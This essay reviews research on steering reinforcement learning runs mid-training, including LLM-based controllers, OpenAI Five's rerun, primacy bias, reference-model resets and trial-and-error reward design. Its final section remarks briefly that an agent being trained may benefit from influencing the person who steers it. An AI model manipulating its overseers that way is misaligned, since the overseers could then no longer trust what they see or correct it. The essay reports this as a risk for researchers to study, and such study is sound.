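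The finding about timing seems more likely to apply to developers. Those who watch a reward curve will probably also step in when it goes flat, some time after the problem began. An interface could help by showing recent progress directly, but it could not copy the measure in the robot study, because V* came from an agent that had already mastered the task. During a first training run, the interface would have to use the learning agent's own estimates, which are least reliable early on.

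The studies also do not show whether explanations lead to better interventions. The engineers who used XRL-DINE and RLExplorer could not control a live run, while the robot supervisors could intervene but saw only the robot's behaviour, without explanations. A supervisor might have learned from an explanation that the robot was about to recover by itself or was attempting a different grasp, but the explanation might equally have distracted them when they needed to act.

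None of these experiments gave developers both explanations and controls for a live training run and then measured how good the resulting agent was. They also did not record how often developers changed a run that was going well, which would be one of the main drawbacks of giving people more controls.

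## Can software steer training in the developer's place?

Unlike the engineers and robot supervisors in the user studies, a program can check a training run every few minutes for weeks without getting tired. Some automated controllers train many agents side by side and copy the better ones. More recent controllers pass a run's telemetry to a language model, which chooses what to change.

### Copying the better run

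In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained between 10 and 80 agents in parallel, each with its own settings. Every one to ten million steps, the program compared an agent's recent rewards with those of the others. In one version, if the agent was in the bottom 20%, the program replaced its neural network and settings with those of a random agent from the top 20%. The program then multiplied each setting by 0.8 or 1.2 and continued training the agent.

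Suppose a developer trains the drone 20 times in parallel with different exploration rates. Most of the drones settle above the car park, but one finds the stadium. Drones in the bottom fifth can then copy that drone's Q-values, and the fault may disappear without anyone working out that the drones explored too little. The method needs a score that ranks the agents, but no explanation. However, 20 runs take 400,000 steps, ten times as many as training one drone, reading its records and retraining it.

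Jaderberg and colleagues compared population-based training with random search, which also trains many agents but never copies them. With the same number of agents and steps, population-based training reached 106% of the human level on a set of 3D tasks, compared with 93% for random search. The scores were 181% and 147% on four Atari games, and 39% and 36% on small StarCraft II tasks.

Part of this gain comes from spreading a lucky discovery to the other agents, which a developer with a single run cannot do. Changing the settings also helped, since copying only the networks worked less well than copying them and adjusting the settings. In another test, agents whose settings changed during training did better than agents that used the final settings from the start. That test favours changing settings, because the final learning rate is often low, which suits the end of a run better than the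 start.

The method also favors short-term gains. An agent that lowers its learning rate often improves quickly, so others copy it, although a higher rate might have led to a better result later. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes this problem and notes that good hand-made schedules often keep the rate high for much of the run. The problem doesn't always occur. On a translation task, Jaderberg and colleagues' method arrived by itself at a schedule similar to a carefully tuned one and slightly outperformed it.

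### A language model at the controls

*AI Training Manager* (Rao and Advani, 2026) uses a language model to steer a single live run. At regular intervals, the training program sends the Manager its current settings, recent measurements and a list of permitted changes. It also sends a history of the Manager's earlier changes, with the expected and actual effects of each.

GPT-5.4 assesses the run and decides whether to intervene. If it does, it names the change, the predicted effect and the measurements to check later. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, turns the decision into a structured command without receiving the telemetry.

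An ordinary program then checks the command against fixed rules. Each setting has an overall range and a limit on how far one decision can move it. If the command is invalid, the Manager gets one more try, and if that is also invalid, the settings stay as they are. These checks block forbidden changes but don't prevent bad changes that the rules permit.

Training continues while the language model prepares its answer, whereas Interactive Training 2 pauses the run until its model answers. In the reinforcement learning experiment, the program would discard any answer that took longer than ten policy updates, but none did. Before applying a change, it rechecked that the run's current state allowed it.

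The Manager can also roll the policy and optimizer back to a checkpoint after a lasting decline. It keeps the current settings rather than restoring the earlier ones, which may have caused the decline. The Manager rolled back only once in six runs, which isn't enough to judge how well rollback works.

In the experiment, a simulated two-joint arm had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. Rao and Advani started from a working PPO recipe and spoiled it in two opposite ways. The over-aggressive version changed its policy too quickly and received small penalties for collisions, while the over-cautious version learned slowly and received large ones. They trained each version for a million steps, with and without the Manager, using three random seeds. The table shows some of the settings and the share of final test episodes in which the arm reached the target safely.

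| | Working recipe | Over-aggressive, left alone | Over-aggressive, with Manager | Over-cautious, left alone | Over-cautious, with Manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 0.0002–0.0009 | 0.00003 | 0.0002–0.0009 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.0014–0.005 | 0.001 | 0.00025–0.001 |
| Clipping range | ±0.20 | ±0.30 | ±0.25–0.30 | ±0.10 | ±0.10–0.12 |
| Collision penalty | 5 | 1 | 10 | 25 | 25–35 |
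| Safe success | 0.695 | 0.121 | 0.764 | 0.413 | 0.705 |

The Manager rescued both versions using the same instructions and controls. With only three runs per condition, its lead over the working recipe could be due to chance.

However, an uncorrected, deliberately bad recipe is easy to beat, and the settings suggest that a simpler controller might have beaten it too. Both versions started with a learning rate that was wrong by a factor of ten, and the Manager moved both rates into the same range but hardly changed the clipping range. Rao and Advani had also reduced exploration in the over-cautious version, but the Manager never raised the entropy bonus and sometimes lowered it further. Correcting the learning rate may therefore account for much of that version's recovery, but Rao and Advani did not test a fixed rule that adjusts only it. They acknowledge that when developers know a fault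 and its remedy in advance, a purpose-built controller is simpler, cheaper and probably more reliable.

A second experiment has a similar weakness. Rao and Advani trained a small language model on so few stories that it began to memorise them. The Manager reduced the final error on unseen stories by 54.3%, but the researchers note that stopping the run early could also have kept that error down.

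In the robot runs, 64 of the Manager's 86 interventions had the full effect it predicted, and 21 had part of it. Some of the predicted improvements might have happened without any intervention, which weakens this evidence.

One further run shows why a controller needs a record of its earlier changes. Rao and Advani started the Manager on the over-aggressive recipe without that record. It intervened at all 24 opportunities, compared with an average of 14 with the record. It kept lowering the entropy bonus and raising the collision penalty before earlier changes had taken effect, like the developer in the earlier example who doubles the reward again after ten updates. Safe success reached only 0.656, though this was a single run.

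### Learning from earlier rounds

The 2025 version of Interactive Training also started from a deliberate fault. Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, at a learning rate that was far too high, the 0.005 mentioned earlier. Another model, o4-mini, read the recent losses and repeatedly halved the rate until training recovered. The comparison run stayed at 0.005 throughout.

In the 2026 version, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the controller. Each round on Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles, had 100 iterations, and GPT-5.5 could change the settings every ten iterations. In the accuracy increase described earlier, from 0.032 to 0.232, the first figure comes from the only round without GPT-5.5 and the second from the best of the seven rounds that used it.

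Comparing the best of seven rounds with a single reference favors the controller. Even if GPT-5.5 had made no difference and the results varied only by chance, the best round would have beaten the reference seven times out of eight. Still, the increase is probably too large to be due to chance alone.

Much of the gain came in the first round with GPT-5.5, which reached at least 0.154. GPT-5.5 had chosen both the starting settings and the changes made during that round, so the effects of planning and steering can't be separated using the score. The next four rounds brought no improvement. In the last of these, training began with the hardest puzzles and stalled. GPT-5.5 then diagnosed the run offline in the developer's place and planned wider clipping, more exploration early on and more time on puzzles of medium difficulty. The final two rounds reached 0.208 and 0.232.

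The language model's fees for Countdown came to $4.22, so cost is no obstacle to repeating the experiment with GPT-5.5 limited to either planning or steering.

### Resuming with new settings

Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMZERO*, combined rollback with new settings. Their system divides training into phases and changes settings only between them. After each phase, a language model studies the measurements and training curves, chooses a checkpoint and proposes settings for the next phase. Every 15 minutes during a phase, a language model also decides whether to stop it early. Most phases inherit the chosen checkpoint's weights but not its optimizer state. The system can return to any earlier checkpoint, so the phases form a tree, and the best path through it becomes the final training strategy. The system can also restart from scratch if the first settings were poor.

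Fang and colleagues tested LLMZero on four sets of questions. Each method trained the same language model, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. The table shows the percentage of test questions the model answered correctly. The general agent was a language model that planned its own experiments and could also resume from checkpoints.

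| | Before training | Standard recipe | Random search | General agent | LLMZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 16.9 | 33.0 | 39.4 | 37.0 | 40.5 |
| Biomedicine | 31.6 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 42.6 |
| Music theory | 51.4 | 65.8 | 74.4 | 80.0 | 82.2 |
| General science | 53.6 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 56.6 | 58.5 |

LLMZero scored highest on every task. It also beat grid search, which tries fixed combinations of settings in turn, by 6–15% in relative terms.

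But LLMZero beat its strongest rivals by only small margins. In music theory, it answered 11 more of the 500 questions correctly than the general agent, but used 4,159 hours of GPU time to the agent's 600. Fang and colleagues describe the budgets as matched, but the agent's budget matched only in the number of iterations. They limited the agent because its language-model fees were 73 times higher overall. In chemistry, LLMZero scored 1.1 points higher than random search, but used more than twice as much GPU time. After its first eight iterations, it was still two points behind.

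Continuing from checkpoints seemed to help. When Fang and colleagues restricted the system to single-phase training in music theory, its score fell from 82.2% to 72.8%.

It is less clear that the system has to respond to each run as it unfolds, since a fixed schedule worked about as well on two of three tasks. Fang and colleagues took the schedule that LLMZero had found for music theory and applied it unchanged to chemistry, general science and biomedicine. It scored 41.3% in chemistry, slightly better than the strategy LLMZero had developed for that task, and 58.3% in general science, almost the same as LLMZero's strategy there. It did clearly worse only in biomedicine, at 36.2%.

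### How much a controller needs to know

Population-based training needs only a score, but a language model steering the training seems to benefit from more detail. In a smaller experiment on music theory, LLMZero reached 61.5% when its language models received the reward along with other measurements, such as how random the trained model's answers were and how far it had drifted from its starting point. When they received only the reward, it reached 49.5%. Ordinary training without any search reached 44.0%.

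This supports the idea that a controller makes better changes when it has more information about the run. However, the difference is 24 questions out of 200, and each score comes from a single search. Another limitation is that the extra information consisted of measurements rather than explanations of why the model preferred one answer to another.

The quality of the language model mattered too. The 61.5% result came from Claude Opus 4.8. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 39.5%, which is worse than leaving training alone.

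Even a controller that interprets the measurements correctly can choose the wrong remedy. Fang and colleagues checked the observations in LLMZero's diagnoses for its best strategies and found every one accurate. In music theory, the system correctly identified that the model was learning quickly, but then tightened five settings at once. Accuracy on the validation questions used to check progress fell from 70.0% to 67.2%. The system's next diagnosis was that it had restricted learning too much, so it loosened the settings, and accuracy rose to 83.0%. That last phase also lasted five times as long as the one before, so some of the improvement may be due to more training.

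*AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives its controller more detailed information about what the model is doing. It divides the work among several software agents, all based on language models. Four of them monitor the run, including one that examines the trained model's answers. This can reveal, for instance, that rewards look wrong because the grading program has a fault.

When the monitors find a problem, three other agents diagnose it independently, criticise each other's proposals and vote. They can test some proposals without further training. For example, before changing a reward rule, they can apply the new version to old answers and check that it corrects past mistakes without creating new ones. A coordinating agent reviews the winning proposal. It applies simple changes while the run continues, but to change the code it stops the run and resumes from a checkpoint. AutoRL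 can therefore repair programming errors like those in the RLExplorer study, which no ordinary control could fix.

When training Qwen3-4B, AutoRL outperformed fixed recipes and a general agent on nine benchmarks. It also supervised a run on coding tasks for 14.7 days and repaired 11 failures that had interrupted training. The share of tasks the model solved at the first attempt rose from 52.29% to 65.13%, but the gain includes whatever ordinary training would have achieved.

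In one Qwen3-4B run, AutoRL's agents made 131 initial proposals and applied 20 plans, all of which refined the existing recipe. They applied none of the three proposals that would have redesigned the learning rule. Tang and colleagues conclude that current agents can supervise and adjust training but struggle to invent fundamentally new methods.

### What people still decide

These experiments show that adjusting familiar settings, such as learning rates and reward weights, can rescue a badly configured run. The controllers usually changed several settings at once. On each of LLMZero's four tasks, the most successful transition changed at least three, so it is hard to tell which changes mattered. The controllers also could not fix some faults. In chemistry, every method scored zero on nine kinds of problem, which Fang and colleagues attribute to abilities the original model lacked, such as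 writing valid molecular formulas.

The results provide little evidence of how software compares with human developers. In the 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, one expert adjusted GPT-2's learning rate by hand and got a lower validation loss than a fixed schedule did, but that was one person working on one supervised task. The other experiments compared software with fixed recipes or other software, so they don't show how a developer with the same controls would have done. A language model can process a long table of measurements in seconds, while a developer may know things that the telemetry leaves out, such as where the stadium is.

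People also set the goals and limits in all these systems. In AutoRL, researchers choose the objectives, the data and the budget, and the agents cannot change how the researchers evaluate the model. Rao and Advani let the Manager change the collision penalty but not the definition of success, which was reaching the target without a collision. The penalty was therefore only a way to teach the arm, and a separate test showed whether the teaching worked.

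A developer who wanted software to adjust the drone's energy penalty would also need to define success separately from that penalty. They might define it as connecting as many phones as possible without using more than 80% of the battery. The software could then try different penalties and measure the results against that standard. Without the standard, it would have no basis for choosing between a drone that connects more phones and one that saves more energy.

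## Does steering beat diagnosing a run and restarting it?

A developer who spots a fault partway through training can correct the run and let it continue, or stop it and restart with a better setup. Both usually require less training than finishing the faulty run and then retraining, so comparing steering only with offline diagnosis overstates the benefit of steering. How much steering improves on restarting depends on how often the correction works.

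### How reliable a rescue has to be

Let C be the number of training steps or the computing time that one complete run takes, and suppose the fault shows after 30% of the run. Offline diagnosis takes 2C, because the developer completes both the faulty run and the corrected one. Stop-and-restart takes 1.3C, which is 0.3C for the abandoned part plus C for the new run. In the drone example, these totals are 40,000 and 26,000 steps.

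Steering costs C if the rescue works. If it fails and the developer finds out only at the end, they have to train again, and the total is 2C. If the rescue works with probability p, the expected cost is

p · C + (1 − p) · 2C = (2 − p)C

This is below 1.3C only if p is greater than 0.7, so a correction that works two times out of three would cost more, on average, than starting again.

Even when steering is better, early detection may account for most of the gain. At p = 0.9, steering takes 1.1C, 0.9C less than offline diagnosis. Stop-and-restart would save 0.7C of that 0.9C, so a tool that explains the run but can only stop it could provide nearly four-fifths of the benefit.

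The threshold of 0.7 depends on when the fault shows and on how long the developer waits to judge the rescue. If the fault shows after a share f of the run, stop-and-restart costs (1 + f)C. If the developer checks the rescue after a further share d and restarts when it has failed, a failed rescue costs (1 + f + d)C. Steering is then cheaper on average when

p > d / (f + d)

| Fault shows after | Cost of stop-and-restart | p needed, judging the rescue at the end | p needed, judging it after a further 10% of the run |
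|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1C | 90% | 50% |
| 30% | 1.3C | 70% | 25% |
| 50% | 1.5C | 50% | 17% |
| 80% | 1.8C | 20% | 11% |

Steering is most likely to beat restarting when a run is far along, because a restart would then discard the most work. Trying a correction that will probably fail can also be reasonable if the developer is prepared to give up on it quickly. However, a good correction may take hundreds of updates to show an effect, so a developer who checks early may abandon one that was working.

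A rescued agent may also need extra training to overcome what it learned before the correction. If that takes a share s of a run, the threshold rises to d / (f + d − s). With f at 0.3 and both d and s at 0.1, p has to exceed 33% instead of 25%. If s is as large as f, steering can't beat restarting even when every rescue works. For example, restarting a drone's run at step 6,000 loses 6,000 steps, so steering saves no steps if the drone needs 6,000 extra ones to unlearn what it learned about the car park.

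The calculation so far assumes that a restart always works, but the developer may have misdiagnosed the fault. Suppose their first diagnosis is right 80% of the time, they discover a wrong one only at the end of the run, and their second is always right. Stop-and-restart then takes 1.5C on average, and steering has to succeed only 50% of the time to match it. But steering would usually fail too if the diagnosis were wrong, so to reach 50% overall, it has to work in more than six out of ten cases where the diagnosis is right.

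Rolling back can repeat less training than a full restart if the agent was training well earlier. If the fault began at 20% of the run and shows at 30%, returning to a checkpoint from just before it began brings the total to 1.1C. The drone has no such checkpoint, because its exploration rate was too low from the first step.

All these figures treat a rescued agent as equal to a freshly trained one. OpenAI had an opportunity to check this in 2019.

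### OpenAI Five and its rerun

The program OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI kept a single training run going from June 2018 to April 2019 while changing it more than twenty times. The team enlarged the neural network, gave the agent new observations and actions, and moved it to new versions of the game. It also tested learning settings on the live run, because separate experiments on that scale would have cost too much.

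The team called the larger changes "surgery". They stopped the run, edited the saved network and resumed training, with the aim that the agent should lose no skill. Suppose the agent receives a new observation, such as the time until a certain bonus appears. The network multiplies its existing observations x by a matrix of weights W. The team extended this matrix with zeros, so that the new observation u had no effect at first:

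[W 0] · [x, u] = Wx

Training then moved the zeros to other values if the observation was useful.

New actions needed more care. At first, a hand-written script decided when a dead hero should pay to return to the game. When the team handed this decision to the agent all at once, the agent chose badly and began to adapt its whole strategy to games full of such mistakes. The team learned to introduce a new action in a small share of games and raise the share gradually. If the agent's skill fell, they went back and tried again more slowly.

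After OpenAI Five had beaten the world champions, the team trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final game version and network.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 180 days, spread over ten months | About two months |
| Computing, in petaflop/s-days | 770 by the championship match, 820 by the end | 150 |
| Result | Beat the world champions 2–0 | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

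Rerun used about a fifth as much computing as OpenAI Five and became the better player. It was still improving when the team stopped training it, whereas OpenAI Five's skill had levelled off.

### What the first run made possible

Rerun is weaker evidence for restarting than it first seems, because the team could not have trained it in 2018. They did not yet have the final network, observations or game version. By the time they ran it, they had also learned which settings mattered. They changed only four during Rerun: the learning rate, the entropy bonus, how far ahead the agent looked for rewards, and how much the heroes shared their rewards. They planned these changes in advance, using lessons from the ten-month run.

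Getting to Rerun therefore took about 970 petaflop/s-days, including the 150 (15%) used to train Rerun itself. The 150 figure alone leaves out the compute used to find the setup.

Berner and colleagues also estimate that restarting after every change would have taken 40 months instead of ten, with twenty restarts of two months each. They call this a naive comparison because in practice they would have made fewer changes. Still, some features mattered only to a highly skilled agent, so the team could not have tested them on a newly started one. One update to the game came out just before the championship, and the team switched to it eight days before the match, which left too little time for a fresh run.

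The five-to-one ratio is only approximate. The figures cover only the processors that updated the network, which made up about 30% of the cost. Berner and colleagues also advise taking OpenAI Five's total "with a large grain of salt". That total includes experiments that another project might have run separately and not counted, and it would have been smaller if the team had restarted halfway and counted only from there.

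Also, most of the surgeries were needed because the team was still building the program and the game kept changing. The comparison is therefore better evidence about carrying a run through planned changes than about rescuing it from a fault. A smaller experiment comes closer to testing a correction. The team took a skilled agent that looked 180 seconds ahead and continued training it separately with that horizon and with several longer ones. The agents with longer horizons won more often against the starting agent, though the gains diminished. This shows that a mid-run change can beat leaving a run alone, but not that it beats a fresh run with the longer horizon.

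### Why a rescued agent may differ from a fresh one

Berner and colleagues had only one run of each kind, so they could not establish why OpenAI Five levelled off below Rerun. They did find one flaw left over from earlier in its training. They had varied how selfishly the heroes played from game to game and given the agent the current setting through 128 learned numbers. They soon dropped the idea, but the numbers stayed because their tools could not easily remove part of a network. When a team member later replaced the numbers with zeros, the agent won about 55% of games against its unaltered self. Training had not made this improvement, possibly because it barely affected the reward.

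An agent's earlier training can also help it. Rerun had access to every item in the game from the beginning, including the Divine Rapier, a powerful weapon that enemies can pick up when its owner dies. Rerun's skill declined as its heroes began to use the weapon. When the team repeated the experiment without it, skill kept rising. OpenAI Five got access to the Rapier only after its heroes had learned to share all their rewards, and Berner and colleagues suspect that this order prevented a similar decline. The final setup of a steered run may therefore fail in a fresh run because it works only for an agent that is already partly trained.

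*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning (2022)* examines a more general cause of lasting effects. Primacy bias is an agent's tendency to overfit its early experience, which impairs its later learning.

Replay buffers can contribute to this. Suppose DQN keeps every step of the drone's run and draws 32 stored steps at random after each new one. When the buffer holds t steps, the algorithm draws any particular one 32/t times on average. Adding this up from step i to step T gives roughly

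32 · ln(T / i)

By the end of 20,000 steps, the algorithm has used an experience from step 100 about 170 times and one from step 10,000 about 22 times. So the drone's first minutes above the car park can shape the network far more than a later visit to the stadium.

To fix this, the researchers periodically reinitialised the last few layers of the network while keeping the replay buffer. They tested this with several algorithms, and for one of them, SPR, the average of the middle half of the scores rose from 0.380 to 0.478. The agent did better after losing part of what it had learned, which suggests that the stored experience was still useful but the network had adapted to it badly.

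This gives a developer an option between steering and restarting. They could raise the DQN drone's exploration rate at step 6,000, reinitialise the last layers and keep the 6,000 recorded steps. The network would then be less biased towards the car park, but it would still have learned nothing about the stadium, because none of the recorded steps would show it.

A neural network can also lose plasticity, meaning it gets worse at learning new things as training goes on. One cause is that some units stop working. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If training shifts the weights so that the input is negative in every state, the unit always outputs zero and no longer receives a learning signal. When the developer then changes the reward, the network has fewer working units with which to learn the new behaviour. A Q-table does not have this problem, because with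 a constant learning rate each entry can change as easily at step 20,000 as at step 1.

But the damage does not always last. In Rao and Advani's robot-arm experiment, the rescued runs finished at about the same level as fresh runs that used a working recipe. Fang and colleagues found that forcing their system to try fresh starts helped only when the original settings were poor.

### Resets during a long run

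Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) used a different kind of reset to keep a language model improving. In *Scaling Up RL*, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. To keep the model from changing too abruptly, they penalised it for moving away from a frozen earlier copy, called the reference policy. But the further the model moved from this copy, the more the penalty outweighed the reward, and learning slowed.

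In a "hard reset", the developers replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained and cleared the optimizer state. They did not change the trained model's weights, unlike resets for primacy bias, which erase part of the network.

The developers divided training into eight stages, which they called runs. They decided what to change by watching validation scores, answer length and how far the model had moved from its reference.

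| Stage | What had happened | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Validation scores became unstable and fell | Hard reset, with the same settings |
| 3 | Scores had improved again | Added instruction-following tasks |
| 4–5 | Answers suddenly grew longer because the model repeated itself and did not stop | Penalised answers that did not end properly |
| 6–7 | Progress levelled off | Doubled the attempts per question to 32 and made two hard resets |
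| 8 | Scores had risen again | Doubled the maximum length to about 16,000 tokens and returned to 16 attempts |

Over about 16,000 GPU hours, the model improved on its starting point by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from learning the required answer format. All three gains also include whatever ordinary training would have achieved without the changes.

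Liu, Diao and colleagues tested the reset more directly. When they extended the first stage, the score on a set of programming problems dropped sharply, but after a reset the validation scores continued to improve. Unlike OpenAI with Rerun, they did not train a fresh model with the final settings, so the result does not show whether the eight stages were better than a single well-planned run. The validation set also included parts of the benchmarks they later reported results on, so some of the reported gains may be too high.

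Sampling temperature controls how varied the model's answers are during training. Liu, Diao and colleagues compared temperatures in the first and seventh stages and found that the higher one worked better in both. This is a reason to be wary of steering by intuition, since developers might expect a strong model to benefit from less variety late in training.

Resetting the reference model does not always stabilise training. *ARMOR (2026)* continued training a model from the point where it began to overfit, using the model's best version so far as the reference. The penalty for moving away from that reference was not enough to keep training both stable and improving.

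The usual penalty, reverse KL divergence, is large when the model gives answers that the reference would rarely give, but it does little to stop the model from abandoning good ones. Suppose the reference solves a problem in three ways, each a third of the time. If the model uses only one of them, the divergence is ln 3, or about 1.1, which is the maximum for a model that stays within those three ways. The divergence in the opposite direction grows without limit as the model's probability of using the other two approaches zero. A model can therefore settle on a shortcut with only a small penalty and lose methods that would have worked on other problems.

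### What shows only during training

Steering can also use information that becomes available only as the agent improves, an advantage the cost model leaves out. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents without giving them the reward function. People compared pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour, and a neural network learned from these comparisons to predict the reward.

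To test whether timing mattered, the researchers gathered comparisons either throughout training or only at the beginning. They used 700 comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. A program made all the comparisons using the true reward, so human error did not affect the results.

Agents whose reward was predicted from early comparisons alone often did badly. In the table-tennis game Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The predicted reward was accurate only for situations like those in the early clips, and could be wrong in the new situations the agents reached as they improved.

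Similarly, before training, a developer can't inspect behaviour that the agent has yet to learn. But the experiment does not compare steering with restarting, which would require another group of agents. The researchers could have kept the comparisons from a complete run and used the resulting reward predictor to train a new agent from scratch. That agent would have had a better reward from its first step.

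Changing the reward during training also required precautions. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the entropy bonus in the robot tasks because a changing reward can leave an agent exploring too little. For Atari, they trained the reward predictor before the agent started learning, to reduce the risk of the agent irreversibly learning a bad policy from poor predictions.

*Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills (2025)* found a similar advantage in training a model on comparisons of its own answers rather than on an existing set of comparisons. Training was more stable, and the smaller of two models performed consistently better. However, the model had generated those answers before this training began, so the result supports gathering feedback on the agent being trained, but not necessarily throughout its training.

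Some faults don't show up in the score that a developer watches. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents (2024)*, agents chose their actions using quantities that people can understand, such as the positions of objects on the screen. The researchers could therefore follow a Pong agent's decisions, and they found that it relied on the vertical position of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's. The opponent is programmed to follow the ball with a short delay, and the ball flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable guide. The researchers checked their finding in a version of the game with an invisible opponent, then worked on correcting such faults with the same readable quantities.

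A reward curve would not have shown this, because the shortcut works as long as the opponent is visible. In the cost model, an explanation can reduce f, the share of the run that passes before the developer notices the fault. A lower f helps stop-and-restart as much as steering.

The diagnosis also suggests a clear correction, which is to hide the opponent's position from the agent. If the developer does this during the run, the agent loses the information it relies on, and its score will probably fall at first. If learning to follow the ball takes longer than the training so far, restarting is faster.

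### A trial that would separate the effects

OpenAI Five, the NVIDIA model and the Pong agents differ in too many ways to show how much of the benefit comes from explanations and how much from controls. Researchers could measure each by giving developers the same set of training programs and randomly assigning each developer to one of four groups.

| Group | What developers see during a run | How they can correct a fault |
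|---|---|---|
| Offline diagnosis | Nothing until the run ends | Retrain with a new setup |
| Explanations with stop-and-restart | Telemetry and explanations | Stop and start again |
| Controls without explanations | Telemetry | Change the live run, or stop and start again |
| Explanations and controls | Telemetry and explanations | Change the live run, or stop and start again |

Developers with steering controls should also be free to restart a run, as they would be in practice. Otherwise, faults that require a fresh run, such as a bug in the code, would count against steering.

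The difference between the two groups with explanations would show what controls add for developers who already understand the run. If developers with explanations and stop-and-restart did better than those diagnosing offline, the reason would be harder to identify, because they would also see the telemetry earlier. A fifth group, with telemetry and a stop button but no explanations, would separate the effect of explanations from the effect of seeing telemetry early. In the drone example, an experienced developer might stop the run after seeing only a flat reward curve.

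Every developer should have the same computing budget, say 2C, and the same number of working hours, including the time spent reading explanations. The drone task would end before developers could study the explanations, so the trial would need runs that last several hours.

The programs should contain different kinds of faults, such as too little exploration, a badly chosen reward weight and a coding error. Some should contain no fault, so that researchers can count how often developers make a working run worse.

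To compare the results, the researchers would turn off exploration and test each developer's final agent in situations that did not appear in its training, such as crowds in new places. They should choose the measure of success in advance. It can't be the training reward, because developers may have changed it. The researchers should also withhold the test results from developers until all the developers have submitted their agents.

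The number of developers needed depends on the size of the difference that the trial has to detect. Let δ be the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation within a group. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

With δ at 0.5, an average developer in the better group would outscore about 69% of the other group. The formula gives 63 developers per group, or 64 after a small correction for estimating the standard deviation. Four groups would need 256 people, compared with 54 in the first XRL-DINE study and 15 in the RLExplorer study. If the researchers tested three differences between groups and tightened the significance level to match, they would need about 84 people per group.

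The trial would need fewer developers if each one worked under two conditions. If a person's two scores had a correlation of 0.5, about 34 developers would be enough, compared with 128 for two separate groups. Unlike the RLExplorer study, the trial would have to vary the order of the conditions and give each person a new program the second time.

Random differences between training runs would raise the number of people needed again. Suppose δ is 0.5 when researchers consider only the differences between developers. If training runs add the same amount of variation, δ falls to 0.35 and each group needs about 126 people. Giving each person several programs and averaging the scores would reduce this noise, but it would require more computing and longer sessions.

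The researchers should also record when each developer noticed the fault, when they judged the rescue and whether it had worked. These records would give estimates of f, d and p for each kind of fault. A developer who found a wrong reward weight 30% of the way through a run could then check whether such rescues succeed more than 70% of the time, or more than 25% if they were willing to give up on a failing rescue early.

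## How can steering make the result worse?

A failed attempt to rescue a training run wastes training time. Steering can also produce a worse agent than leaving the run alone would have, and the dashboard may not show it. This can happen when the developer tunes the reward until the visible measures look good, acts on a wrong explanation, or intervenes so often that the agent learns from the interventions themselves. In some setups, the agent can even benefit from influencing the person who steers it.

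### Tuning the reward to what is visible

Most developers arrive at a reward function by trial and error. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) asked researchers how they had designed the rewards for their driving agents. All eight teams that answered had adjusted the reward by hand until the agent learned a satisfactory policy. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. Steering makes trial and error easier because the developer can try the next adjustment without waiting for a run to end.

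Booth and colleagues tested how much a reward function's success depends on the rest of the setup. They used an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

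The researchers trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 of these reward functions, ten agents for each, and ranked the functions by true score. They then changed the discount factor γ or the learning rate and repeated the process. The new rankings were almost unrelated to the old ones. When γ went from 0.99 to 0.8, the rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Ignoring ties, about 53.5% of pairs of reward functions kept their order, compared with the 50% expected by chance. One function scored about seven times as high at 0.8 as at 0.99. A developer might well change γ during a run, and a reward function tuned before then could stop working.

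Switching algorithms had a similar effect on 107 expert-written reward functions. In the most extreme case, agents trained on one function averaged 232,055 steps without hunger with DDQN, a refinement of DQN, and 107 with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm. When Booth and colleagues repeated that comparison 30 times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference was real, but the first measurement exaggerated it because they had picked this case for its extreme result. A developer who keeps whichever reward looked best on the dashboard overestimates that reward for the same reason, and usually doesn't do 30 more runs to correct the estimate.

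Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, 17 of them PhD students, an hour to train the best agent they could. Participants chose the reward function, the algorithm and its settings, and could win a $10 bonus if their agent ranked in the top ten. They tried about four reward functions each. The researchers looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and whose final one worked at least in the easier layouts. For 15 of these 22 (68%), a discarded reward function clearly beat the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms.

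That figure probably overstates the problem. The paper defines a reward function as overfit if it does better than an alternative in the setup where the developer tuned it, but worse across setups in general. The study never tested the experts' own setups, so it also counted people who had simply picked a worse function. The bonus depended only on the expert's own combination, so nobody had a reason to make the reward work with other algorithms.

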